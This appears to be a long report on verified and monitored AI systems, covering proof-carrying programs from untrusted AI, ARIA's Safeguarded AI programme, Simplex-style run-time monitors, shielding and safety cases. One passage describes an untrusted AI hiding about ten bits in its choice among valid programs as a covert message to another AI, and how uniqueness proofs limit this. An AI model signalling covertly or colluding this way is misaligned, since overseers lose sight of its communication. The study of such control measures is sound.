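Omohundro disputes Dickson's claim that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete rules. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers already have formal models of fluids, elastic materials and circuits, and Omohundro believes they can ground these models in the fundamental laws. Some researchers have begun to write parts of chemical physics in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

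A sceptical commenter offered to bet against Carroll's claim at high odds. He also argued that even a complete fundamental theory would not give engineers what they need. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibre, friction and semiconductors, choose them partly by experiment, and build in large margins for what the approximations omit. He doubted that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could predict the unusual forms of ice that appear under high pressure.

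Another participant defended the physics, arguing that an unlimited computer running the known laws would calculate the correct freezing point of water. He also said that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out and why they can ignore it. But his claim was about what is possible in principle, and he said he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

Their positions are compatible because the laws may be complete even if the calculation is infeasible. Describing the quantum state of just 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, can take about 10⁹⁰ numbers. Engineers therefore need approximations, and a proof that uses one needs a proved limit on the approximation's error. A physicist's well-founded judgement that an effect is negligible is good evidence, but it does not prove a limit on the error.

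The fundamental laws of physics do not describe the condition of a particular object, whether a transistor or a steel beam, so someone has to measure it. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro himself warns that an adversary could interfere with the manufacture of a steel beam and so invalidate the mechanical engineer's assumptions.

His best reply to Dickson is that people can design physical machines, as they do programs, to be easier to verify. An engineer can choose materials with predictable behaviour, shield a circuit from outside signals and keep a robot behind a fence. Each choice makes the world model simpler and its assumptions easier to check. This approach works less well when the task requires an open environment, as driving in a city does.

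### A program that comes with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want an untrusted AI to write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, which people write with help from AI. The program runs only if a small, trusted checker finds the proof valid. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect anyone to verify a large neural network directly, and nobody needs to understand the AI that wrote the program or know whether it has good intentions.

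Suppose 10% of an AI's programs are correct and a set of tests catches 95% of the incorrect ones. Of every 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 45 incorrect ones pass, so 31% of the accepted programs are wrong. A sound proof checker accepts no program that violates the specification, so a low success rate increases the computing time needed but does not make the accepted programs less reliable. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing a correct program with a valid proof, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one.

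An AI can hide information in its choice among solutions that would pass the check. If 1,024 different programs would all pass, its choice can carry ten bits, perhaps as a message to another AI. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which limits it to one bit. Uniqueness is realistic for some mathematical problems but not for most programs, which can be written in many ways, so she also suggests limiting the number of choices.

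The program also needs information about the world. An AI might write a brake controller and prove that it always leaves enough room, provided the measured distance is accurate to within a metre. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the proof assumes that the network is that accurate. Replacing a learned controller with a verified program therefore still leaves the distance-estimating network, which is harder to verify.

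Success rates at theorem proving rose quickly even before the current generation of models. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of MetaMath theorems in 2020, and that a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. Ammann reports a rise from 26% to 63% in about a year on miniF2F, a collection of formally stated competition problems. These rates are now old, and none of them measures success at producing verified software. A benchmark supplies a precise statement to prove, but for verified software someone also has to write the specification, and the AI has to write a program that meets it and often prove thousands of connected statements. If a program needs 1,000 proofs and an AI finds each with probability 99%, it finds them all on the first try only about once in 23,000 attempts. It can retry the ones that fail, so the success rate for single theorems gives little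 idea of how much work it takes to verify a whole program.

By 2026, AI systems could write long programs much faster than people could verify them. Ammann's research plan *Safeguarded AI*, published that May, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools, a job estimated to take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The test is evidence of programming ability but not of an ability to prove programs correct. Ammann writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and she treats how far AI can change this as an open question.

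In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, one commenter predicted that requiring a program and a proof for every potentially dangerous use of AI would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Tegmark and Omohundro partly support this by acknowledging that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program by hand. A company that replaced its chatbot with a verified program would probably lose its customers to a rival that kept using a learned one.

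Ammann hopes to reduce the disadvantage by reusing world models and specifications across many systems, so that each new proof takes less work. That could work for electricity grids, where the same equations apply to many controllers. For uses where proof still takes a lot of work, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard that prevents powerful hardware from running unproved code, so that no rival could gain by avoiding proof. Their technical proposal therefore depends on international agreement. Ammann wrote in 2026 that timely agreement even on a system of checked outputs had become less likely, which makes the commenter's objection harder to dismiss.

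### The bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a small test of the whole approach, a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic who also offered to bet on the GPU question, called it a "beautifully compact crux". He predicted that either nobody would attempt it or the attempt would fail in design, manufacture or use.

Ordinary pin locks are vulnerable because they reveal information to the person picking them. A lock with five pins, each with ten possible heights, has 100,000 combinations. But slight irregularities in a real lock often let a picker feel when one pin is in the right position, so she can set the pins one at a time in at most 50 tries. Omohundro suggests separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing a picker can reach reveals the correct pattern.

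A proof would have to define picking and model how the parts can move, for example as rigid bodies made to certain tolerances. A picker might then succeed by bending a part slightly, listening to the mechanism or using an electronic key that adjusts itself. Another commenter thought that defining "pick a lock" was a large part of the difficulty and that an arbiter should judge the definition afterwards.

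Hatfield-Dodds put up $10,000 against $1,000 from a supporter of the approach, apparently Goldhaber. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design, if the proof does not show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
- If the lock passes that stage, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
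- If no credible attempt takes place, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it in advance.

At these stakes, the supporter breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 11 (about 9%). He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10% because he had expected at least one relevant project linking software to a physical device to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, since he was unsure how much AI tools might speed up the work. No verified design or manufactured lock appears in the public discussion of the bet.

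If Hatfield-Dodds wins at the first deadline because nobody tried, the result will not show that the project is impossible. A lock that reached the second stage would provide better evidence. But the two sides agreed to settle a dispute about proof by having people try to pick real locks, and a few failed attempts would not rule out a method nobody had thought of.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

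The largest practical test of these ideas in this report is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check the outputs of more powerful AI, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

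ARIA has since cancelled a planned £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning and moved the money to general tools for writing models and proofs. It also dropped a second round of funding for applications that control physical processes, though existing projects could continue to their scheduled end. In one of these, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

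The focus is now cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents, as well as code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further call that offers each team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million, with a proposal deadline of 31 October 2026. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system they verify.

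This change fits Dickson's view that proof works best for software, but ARIA gives other reasons for it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, says that AI has progressed faster than expected in the first plan and that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA (2025) adds that information technology projects produce results sooner. The change also has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military programme. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, among them a helicopter that carries people. The proofs covered the software and did not show that the helicopter would stay in the air.

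When ARIA reorganised its research portfolio in August 2026, it moved the programme's research area, which Dalrymple (2023) set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says that the area's remit continues in full and that the move affected no active funding. The programme's longer-term aims still include energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems. Ammann's plan leaves open whether ARIA will invite further applications in 2027.

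## Run-time monitors around unproved components

When nobody can verify a learned component, engineers can often still use it by placing a small verified program between it and the machinery. This run-time monitor checks each action before the machine carries it out, and switches control to a safe fallback if the check fails. The proof covers the monitor and the fallback, and does not depend on how the learned component works.

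### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. The name dates from 1998, and Lui Sha, one of the people behind it, later described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity", as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues recount in *ASTM F3269*. The machine repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the machine's current state.
2. The unverified controller proposes an action.
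3. The monitor predicts the state at the next check and tests whether it is recoverable, meaning that the fallback could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If it is, the machine carries out the action. If not, the fallback takes over.

The fallback can perform much worse than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two need not do the same things, so a car's fallback may only brake. The monitor has to test whether the fallback can still recover the system, because a test for immediate danger comes too late. A car one metre from a wall at 30 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no fallback can prevent the crash.

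Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out the assumptions behind such a guarantee for self-driving cars. With the addition of timing and isolation, the car never hits an obstacle if all of these premises hold:

- The car starts in a recoverable state.
- From any recoverable state, the fallback leads to another recoverable state.
- The monitor approves an action only if it leads to a recoverable state.
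- The sensors are accurate to within their stated errors, and the brakes work as the model describes.
- The obstacles behave as the model describes. In the model that Bansal and colleagues use, they stand still.
- The monitor finishes each check on time, and the unverified controller cannot interfere with it.

The proof uses the invariant that the car is always in a recoverable state. In every cycle the car carries out either an approved action or the fallback's action, and both lead from one recoverable state to another. The theorem therefore holds whatever the learned controller proposes.

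### One cycle of the braking car

Suppose the car from the previous section brakes at 8 m/s² and its monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The speedometer reads 30 m/s and is accurate to within 0.5 m/s. The distance sensor reads 65 m and is accurate to within 1 m. The learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s².

The monitor must use the worst values consistent with the readings, a speed of 30.5 m/s and a distance of 64 m. By the next check, the car would travel 3.06 m and reach 30.7 m/s. It would then need 30.7²/16, or 58.9 m, to stop. The total of 62.0 m is less than 64 m, so the monitor allows the action.

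A tenth of a second later, the readings are 30.2 m/s and 62 m, and the controller proposes the same acceleration again. The monitor now assumes 30.7 m/s and 61 m. The car would travel 3.1 m before the next check and then need 59.7 m to stop. The total of 62.8 m is more than 61 m, so the check fails and the fallback brakes. If the readings are exact, the car stops 5 m from the obstacle. If both errors are as large as the sensors allow, it stops about 2 m away.

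| What the monitor allows for at 30 m/s | Smallest acceptable distance reading |
|---|---|
| Braking only | 56.3 m |
| Also travel and acceleration before the next check | 60.0 m |
| Also the error in measured speed | 62.0 m |
| Also the error in measured distance | 63.0 m |

If the monitor ran every half second, the last figure would rise to 78.5 m. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car needs another 6 m.

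### Tests on a pendulum, a rover and a fighter jet

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical Simplex systems with neural networks as the main controllers. One balanced a pole on the end of a rotating arm. Its state **x** consists of two angles and two rotation speeds, and the monitor treated the state as recoverable if

**x**ᵀP**x** < 1

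where P is a table of numbers that the researchers computed from a model of the pendulum. The value is 0 when the pole is upright and still. The fallback took over when it reached 1 and returned control only when it fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching back and forth. When a strong push caused the network to start losing its balance, the fallback recovered it.

This monitor tested the current state instead of the predicted one, so a single bad command could, in theory, carry the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Without the prediction, the pendulum lacks the full guarantee, as Nesti and colleagues acknowledge. They left the prediction out because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments.

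Their other system was a wheeled rover in a corridor. Its monitor measured distances with a laser scanner. As obstacles came closer, it limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover. The researchers set the distance for each step by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

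Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Their software, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates how much room h it would leave. It then blends two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

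The engineers choose the constant β. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. When βh is 2, the pilot's command still has a weight of 86%, and when h reaches 0, the backup has complete control.

In five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails completed all 14 test points. In the altitude test, the jet stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits. The measured g-force exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the model of how the jet responds to commands was too simple. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the floor.

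The flights are good evidence that this kind of monitor can work on a real aircraft, but the pilot was a human, not an AI. The formal guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind.

### ModelPlex

A monitor can also test whether the real system still matches the model. ModelPlex derives such a test from a verified model by theorem proving. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), engineers use ModelPlex monitors like Simplex monitors, but each has a correctness proof and checks compliance with the whole model, not only the controller's choices.

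Suppose an engineer has proved the car safe for every deceleration b of at least 4 m/s². While it brakes, the model allows it to go from distance d and speed v to distance d′ and speed v′ in τ seconds if some b of at least 4 satisfies

v′ = v − bτ and d′ = d − vτ + bτ²/2

The car's computer cannot try every possible b as it drives, so the method eliminates b in advance. The first equation gives b = (v − v′)/τ, and substituting this into the second leaves

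v − v′ ≥ 4τ and d − d′ = τ(v + v′)/2

The computer can check these two conditions almost instantly. After one second of braking, the speed must have fallen by at least 4 m/s. If ice reduces b to 1 m/s², the speed falls by only 1 m/s and the test fails.

The monitor must allow for measurement error. If a speedometer is accurate to 0.5 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 1 m/s, so the monitor must accept a measured fall of 3 m/s. It would still detect the ice, where the measured fall is at most 2 m/s. But over a tenth of a second, the required fall is only 0.4 m/s, which is too small to distinguish from measurement error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state.

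A failed test shows that the proof no longer applies, but the failure may come too late. At 30 m/s on this ice, the car needs 450 m to stop, and a monitor using b = 4 may already have let it get within about 120 m of the obstacle. The engineer needs to measure the road's grip while the car still has enough room to stop.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies ModelPlex to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for how self-driving cars should keep their distance. The design combines a safety proof, completed in advance, with a test of whether the model has a run from one observed state to the next. The test addresses whether the verified model represents real driving, which the proof leaves open.

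### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying actions and receiving rewards. Some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. A shield blocks dangerous actions both during and after training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield as external to the learning rule, so engineers can combine it with any learning algorithm.

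To build a shield, an engineer needs a model with probabilities, like the one for the radio link. Software calculates the risk that each action in each state will lead to a violation, and the shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a limit δ. Suppose a robot walks along rows of squares beside a pool of lava, and at each step has a 5% chance of slipping one row towards the lava. One slip is fatal from the nearest row, but it takes two slips in succession from the second row and three from the third. The risks are about 0.05, 0.0025 and 0.0001. With δ = 0.01, the robot may walk in the second row, and with δ = 0.001 it has to stay in the third.

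These risks add up if the limit applies to each step. After a hundred steps, the total risk in the second row is about 22%, so the engineer has to consider the length of the task when choosing δ.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in a simulated world of this kind, with a slippery path beside lava. Agents with shields set at 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

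*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a shield whose model is learned from data. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, its measured probability of staying safe was 1.000. Of two methods without a shield, one matched this and the other scored 0.910, so staying safe on this simple task did not require a shield. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the robot stayed safe, but the shield intervened at every step, leaving the backup controller in control throughout.

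Evidence from physical machines is more limited. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, lists shielding autonomous systems in the real world as future work.

### The aviation standard

Aircraft certification normally requires evidence about how the manufacturer developed each component, which is hard to provide for a neural network. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers an alternative called run-time assurance, which lets the manufacturer use an unassured component if assured ones keep its behaviour within safe bounds. The assured components are an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function.

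Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft this edition, explain that the monitor and the other protective parts must meet the level of assurance that the unassured component's job would require. The designer also has to examine every condition in which the unassured component will operate. The aircraft may operate in a condition only if a monitor can detect misbehaviour there and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. For example, if a drone's only recovery function is a parachute that needs 30 m to open, the drone needs another to fly below that height.

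The standard also aims to let manufacturers update the unassured component after certification without repeating most of the approval work. This is valuable for learned software, which changes often. But the standard doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, and each manufacturer still has to show that its own monitor, margins and recovery function are adequate.

One of the standard's worked examples is automatic ground-collision avoidance. Singletary and colleagues describe such a system, which rolls the aircraft's wings level and pulls up when it predicts a collision with the ground. The task suits a monitor because the danger is easy to define and the same recovery usually works.

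### Wrong sensors and shared faults

A monitor that works correctly can still allow a collision if its sensor reading is wrong. If an obstacle is 40 m away but the sensor reads 70 m, the monitor lets a car at 30 m/s accelerate, and the car can no longer stop in time.

Even with a working sensor, the monitor that Bansal and colleagues use is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle's height is at least kx + c, where k and c depend on the laser scanner and the software. If k is 0.01 and c is 0.1 m, the monitor is certain to detect a half-metre obstacle only within 40 m. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² must then stay below about 25 m/s to stop in that distance, and any delay lowers this limit. The safe speed therefore depends on the smallest obstacle the engineer decides to consider.

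A common-cause failure can disable the controller and the monitor together. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. In the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, the main controller steered by a laser scanner and used a camera only to recognise the end of the course. The monitor used only the scanner, so a camera fault could not mislead it, but a scanner fault could affect both the monitor and the controller.

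Bansal and colleagues analyse which learned outputs a monitor can safely use. They rule out any output that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one error could make both the detector and the monitor miss an obstacle. They allow the monitor to use learned lane detection, which does not feed the obstacle detector, and prove that the car stays safe when the obstacle detector is the only part that fails.

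The proof does not cover the case where both detectors fail. Suppose f₁ is the chance that a lane error alone causes a system failure, f₂ is the chance that an unprotected obstacle error does, and f₃ is the chance that the lane error also misleads the monitor. If both detectors are wrong, the system fails with probability f₁ when the monitor ignores lanes, and with probability

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

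when it uses them. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but with f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.9, the probability rises from 10% to 83%. How much this matters depends on how often both detectors fail together. In their experiment, both were outputs of the same neural network and used the same sensors, so joint failures could be much more common than independence would suggest.

### Needless interventions and missing fallbacks

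Bansal and colleagues accepted this risk because a monitor brakes too often if it ignores lanes. In a driving simulator, they made the learned driver miss a stationary obstacle and ran each test ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | Hit it in all 10 runs | Finished all 10 runs |
| With a monitor that ignores lanes | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 1 of 10 |
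| With a monitor that uses lanes | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to the planning software and let it propose a new action before braking. The car then finished 29 of 39 runs. These results are encouraging, but the main tests had no other traffic.

Even a low rate of false alarms can cause frequent needless stops. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm in 10,000 checks causes three or four needless stops an hour. Designers can reduce false alarms by proving that more states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that fast, precomputed checks become too cautious when the certificates behind them are restrictive. A vehicle must also complete its mission as well as avoid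 collisions, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most driving monitors do not check whether it still can.

Some tasks have no safe fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and the level turn that Guardrails uses is safe only while the fuel lasts. Turning off an infusion pump prevents an overdose but may harm a patient who depends on the drug. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, a risk left out by the assumption that obstacles are stationary. The engineer then has to find a better fallback, limit where the system operates, or do without the guarantee.

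### Harms that no simple monitor can recognise

A chatbot can fall back on withholding its answer, but deciding when to do so is difficult because nobody has a short formula that identifies harmful text. A learned classifier can serve as the monitor, though it is as hard to verify as other learned components. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) makes the general point that if a monitor's decisions require a complex or learned function, assuring the whole system is at least as difficult as assuring the monitored component.

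Such a classifier can still be useful. Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It stops 990 harmful answers, misses 10, and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. The 99% and 1% are measured rates, so they may change when users or topics change.

Software agents, which carry out tasks on computers, are easier to monitor when the harm has a precise definition. A verified monitor can enforce a £100 spending limit or a ban on deleting files outside one folder, but it cannot detect whether a permitted purchase is foolish. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A gate can enforce the approval procedure for each change, but the judgement that the change is sensible remains probabilistic.

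### Physical limits on speed, force and reach

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes physically limiting the speed, force and reach of an AI-controlled machine, whatever its software does. Young compares these limits to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, regardless of any program's instructions.

Young bases the proposal partly on an argument that nobody can fully specify harm. It treats harm as a random variable O and the specification as another variable I, and concludes that the information they share is always less than the information in O:

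I(O; I) < H(O)

Standard information theory shows only that the left side cannot exceed the right. The two are equal if the specification settles every case, so the strict inequality holds only if it leaves some cases open. That is plausible for a concept like harm, but the mathematics does not establish it. The case for physical limits does not depend on this argument, because limits on speed and force are useful even if someone eventually writes a perfect specification.

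If the braking car's motor and gears cannot drive it faster than 10 m/s on a level road, it can stop within 50 m even on ice where its braking deceleration b is 1 m/s², compared with 450 m at 30 m/s. The engineer needs to know much less about the road, and a software fault cannot raise the car's top speed. However, the car is no longer useful on a motorway.

Engineers still need evidence that physical limits work. A fuse or a speed governor can be faulty or wear out, so they have to test samples and inspect the devices in use, as they do with transistors. Someone also has to choose the limits, and a safe value depends on the task. A robot arm that moves slowly enough to be harmless when holding a sponge can still injure someone when holding a knife. Limits on movement also don't prevent harmful text or a mistaken bank transfer.

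Young's paper is a three-page outline of ongoing work and does not describe a device or an experiment. The basic idea is sound, since engineers have long used fuses, governors and mechanical stops, but the proposed theory of how physical limits would reduce what software has to get right is untested.

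## Safety cases that combine proof, tests and judgement

A safety case combines the several kinds of support usually needed to show that a machine with a learned component is safe, such as a proof about its monitor, measurements of its chip, and an engineer's judgement that its tests resemble real use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

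A safety case starts with a top claim about the whole system and divides it into sub-claims, which may divide further. Evidence, such as a proof or a test report, supports each of the lowest claims. At every step, an argument explains why the claims or evidence below are enough to establish the claim above. The case should also record doubts and what the engineers did about them. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the requirement for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the practice of organising it around claims and evidence to the 1990s.

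### A case for a learned braking system

One example is an emergency braking system that acts when a driver fails to brake for a stationary obstacle. A neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images, and a short program applies the brakes when the car has just enough room to stop. Both run on an AI chip. The safety case's top claim is that, at speeds up to 25 m/s, the system fails to stop the car in time in at most 1 in 1,000 such emergencies.

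| Lowest claim | Support | Evidence | Failures per million emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops the car in time if its inputs are accurate, the brakes work as modelled and the chip follows its instructions | Proved | Machine-checked proof | 0 |
| The chip's design follows the instruction manual | Proved | Proofs about the circuits | 0 |
| The chip in the car behaves as designed | Measured | Life tests, and a self-test at every start | 10 |
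| The network's distance estimate is accurate to within 1 m | Measured | 4,000 staged emergencies with no larger error | 750 |
| The road has the grip that the proof assumes, or a monitor has already slowed the car to compensate | Monitored | 30,000 trials of the monitor without a failure | 100 |
| The tests resemble real emergencies | Judged | Review by engineers | |
| This list covers every way the system can fail | Judged | Analysis of hazards | |

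The chances of failure add up to 860 per million, below the limit of 1,000. Adding them is safe even if the failures share causes, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances.

The figures for the network and the monitor come from the zero-failure bound. The monitored claim needs this evidence too, because it depends on the monitor working. The figure for the chip combines the life test described earlier with the self-test's fault coverage. The life test supported a failure rate below 167 FIT. If the car runs for an hour a day over ten years, the chip has at most about a 610 in a million chance of developing a fault. If the self-test catches 99% of faults, about 6 in a million cars still have an undetected one at the end. If it catches only 70%, the share that Meta's short tests found within 15 days, the number rises to about 183. Assuming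 that each of these faults could defeat the braking system, the total becomes 1,033 per million, and the top claim no longer follows.

### How confidence combines

The figure of 860 describes how often the system would fail if every claim in the table were true, and confidence is how sure the engineers are of those claims. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a coin. The result of 100 tosses is uncertain even if the coin is fair, and not knowing whether it is fair adds a separate uncertainty.

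Suppose the engineers hold these degrees of belief:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Each of the two proved claims | 99.9% |
| Each of the claims about the chip, the network and the grip monitor | 95% |
| The tests resemble real emergencies | 80% |
| The list is complete | 90% |

If each step of the argument is deductive and the claims are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures:

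0.999² × 0.95³ × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62

They also describe a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts. The seven doubts here total about 45%, so confidence in the top claim is at least about 55%, whether or not the claims are independent. That confidence cannot exceed 80%, because the top claim relies on the judgement about the tests, which has a confidence of 80%.

That judgement limits confidence in the whole case. Making both proofs certain would raise the product by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Running about 6,100 staged emergencies instead of 4,000 could raise the engineers' confidence in the network from 95% to 99%, which would raise the product to 64%. But evidence that raised their confidence in the realism of the tests from 80% to 95% would raise the product to 73%. They might get that evidence by comparing the staged emergencies with recordings of real ones.

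Multiplying the doubts left by two sets of evidence for the same claim is risky because both sets may share a source of error. Suppose engineers test the network on a track and in a simulator, and each set of results leaves a 10% doubt. If the doubts were independent, the chance that both sets were misleading would be only 1%. But suppose the same program decides whether the network passes in both places, and there is a 5% chance that this program hides failures. The combined doubt is then at least 5%, however many tests the engineers run.

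A shared cause has the opposite effect on claims that must all be true. If unrealistic tests would undermine the claims about both the network and the grip monitor, those claims tend to be false together, so multiplying the confidence in each understates the confidence that both are true. An engineer therefore has to know how the claims are connected to tell whether her result is too high or too low.

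The calculation also leaves out doubts that nobody has listed. If the engineers dropped the claim that their list is complete, the product would rise from 62% to 68%, although the car would be no safer.

More elaborate mathematics has not solved these problems. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments. By slightly changing the proposers' own examples, they showed that every method could give implausible results, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer labels such as "high" and "medium", though labels also need rules. They suggest that 15 to 25 claims with high confidence might together give medium confidence. If "high" means 95% and the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 46% for 15 claims and 28% for 25.

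An engineer can be more confident in a weaker claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, someone who is 90% sure that a system meets safety integrity level 3, the second most demanding of four levels in common use, might be 99% sure that it meets level 2. The remaining 1% of doubt still matters, because an engineer who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies, and assumes that otherwise it always fails, can only support a limit of about 11 failures in 1,000.

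### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to make safety cases more rigorous. In many existing cases, the sub-claims strongly support the claim above them without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above must be true. This often requires an extra claim, such as that the list of failures is complete.

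Trying to make the braking case deductive exposes a gap in it. The proof assumes that all the program's inputs, including the car's speed, are accurate, but the table has no claim that the speedometer is right. Suppose an owner fits tyres 5% larger than the originals. At 25 m/s, the speedometer reads 23.8 m/s. With a braking deceleration of 4 m/s², the program allows 71 m to stop when the car needs 78 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 27 km/h. The engineers must add a claim about speed and find evidence for it, or the top claim does not follow.

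A defeater is a doubt that could overturn a claim. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or is irrelevant to the claim. For example, the 4,000 staged emergencies might have tested an earlier version of the network. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that the current network misjudged a distance by 5 m.

To find undercutting defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

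[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is its probability if c is false. Suppose a good network makes a large error once in 10,000 emergencies and a bad one once in 1,000. The good network passes 4,000 independent tests with probability 0.67 and the bad one with probability 0.018, so the measure is about 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. But if the program that judges the tests passes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the measure is 0. The same clean record is then worthless.

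Asking this question can also reveal that a claim is too vague. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually do that if nobody counts the failures. The reliability calculation requires the stronger claim that the system passed N tests in succession and had no other failures.

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they can easily overlook defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The original case is ready when the engineers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may accept small remaining doubts, but must examine them and record the decision.

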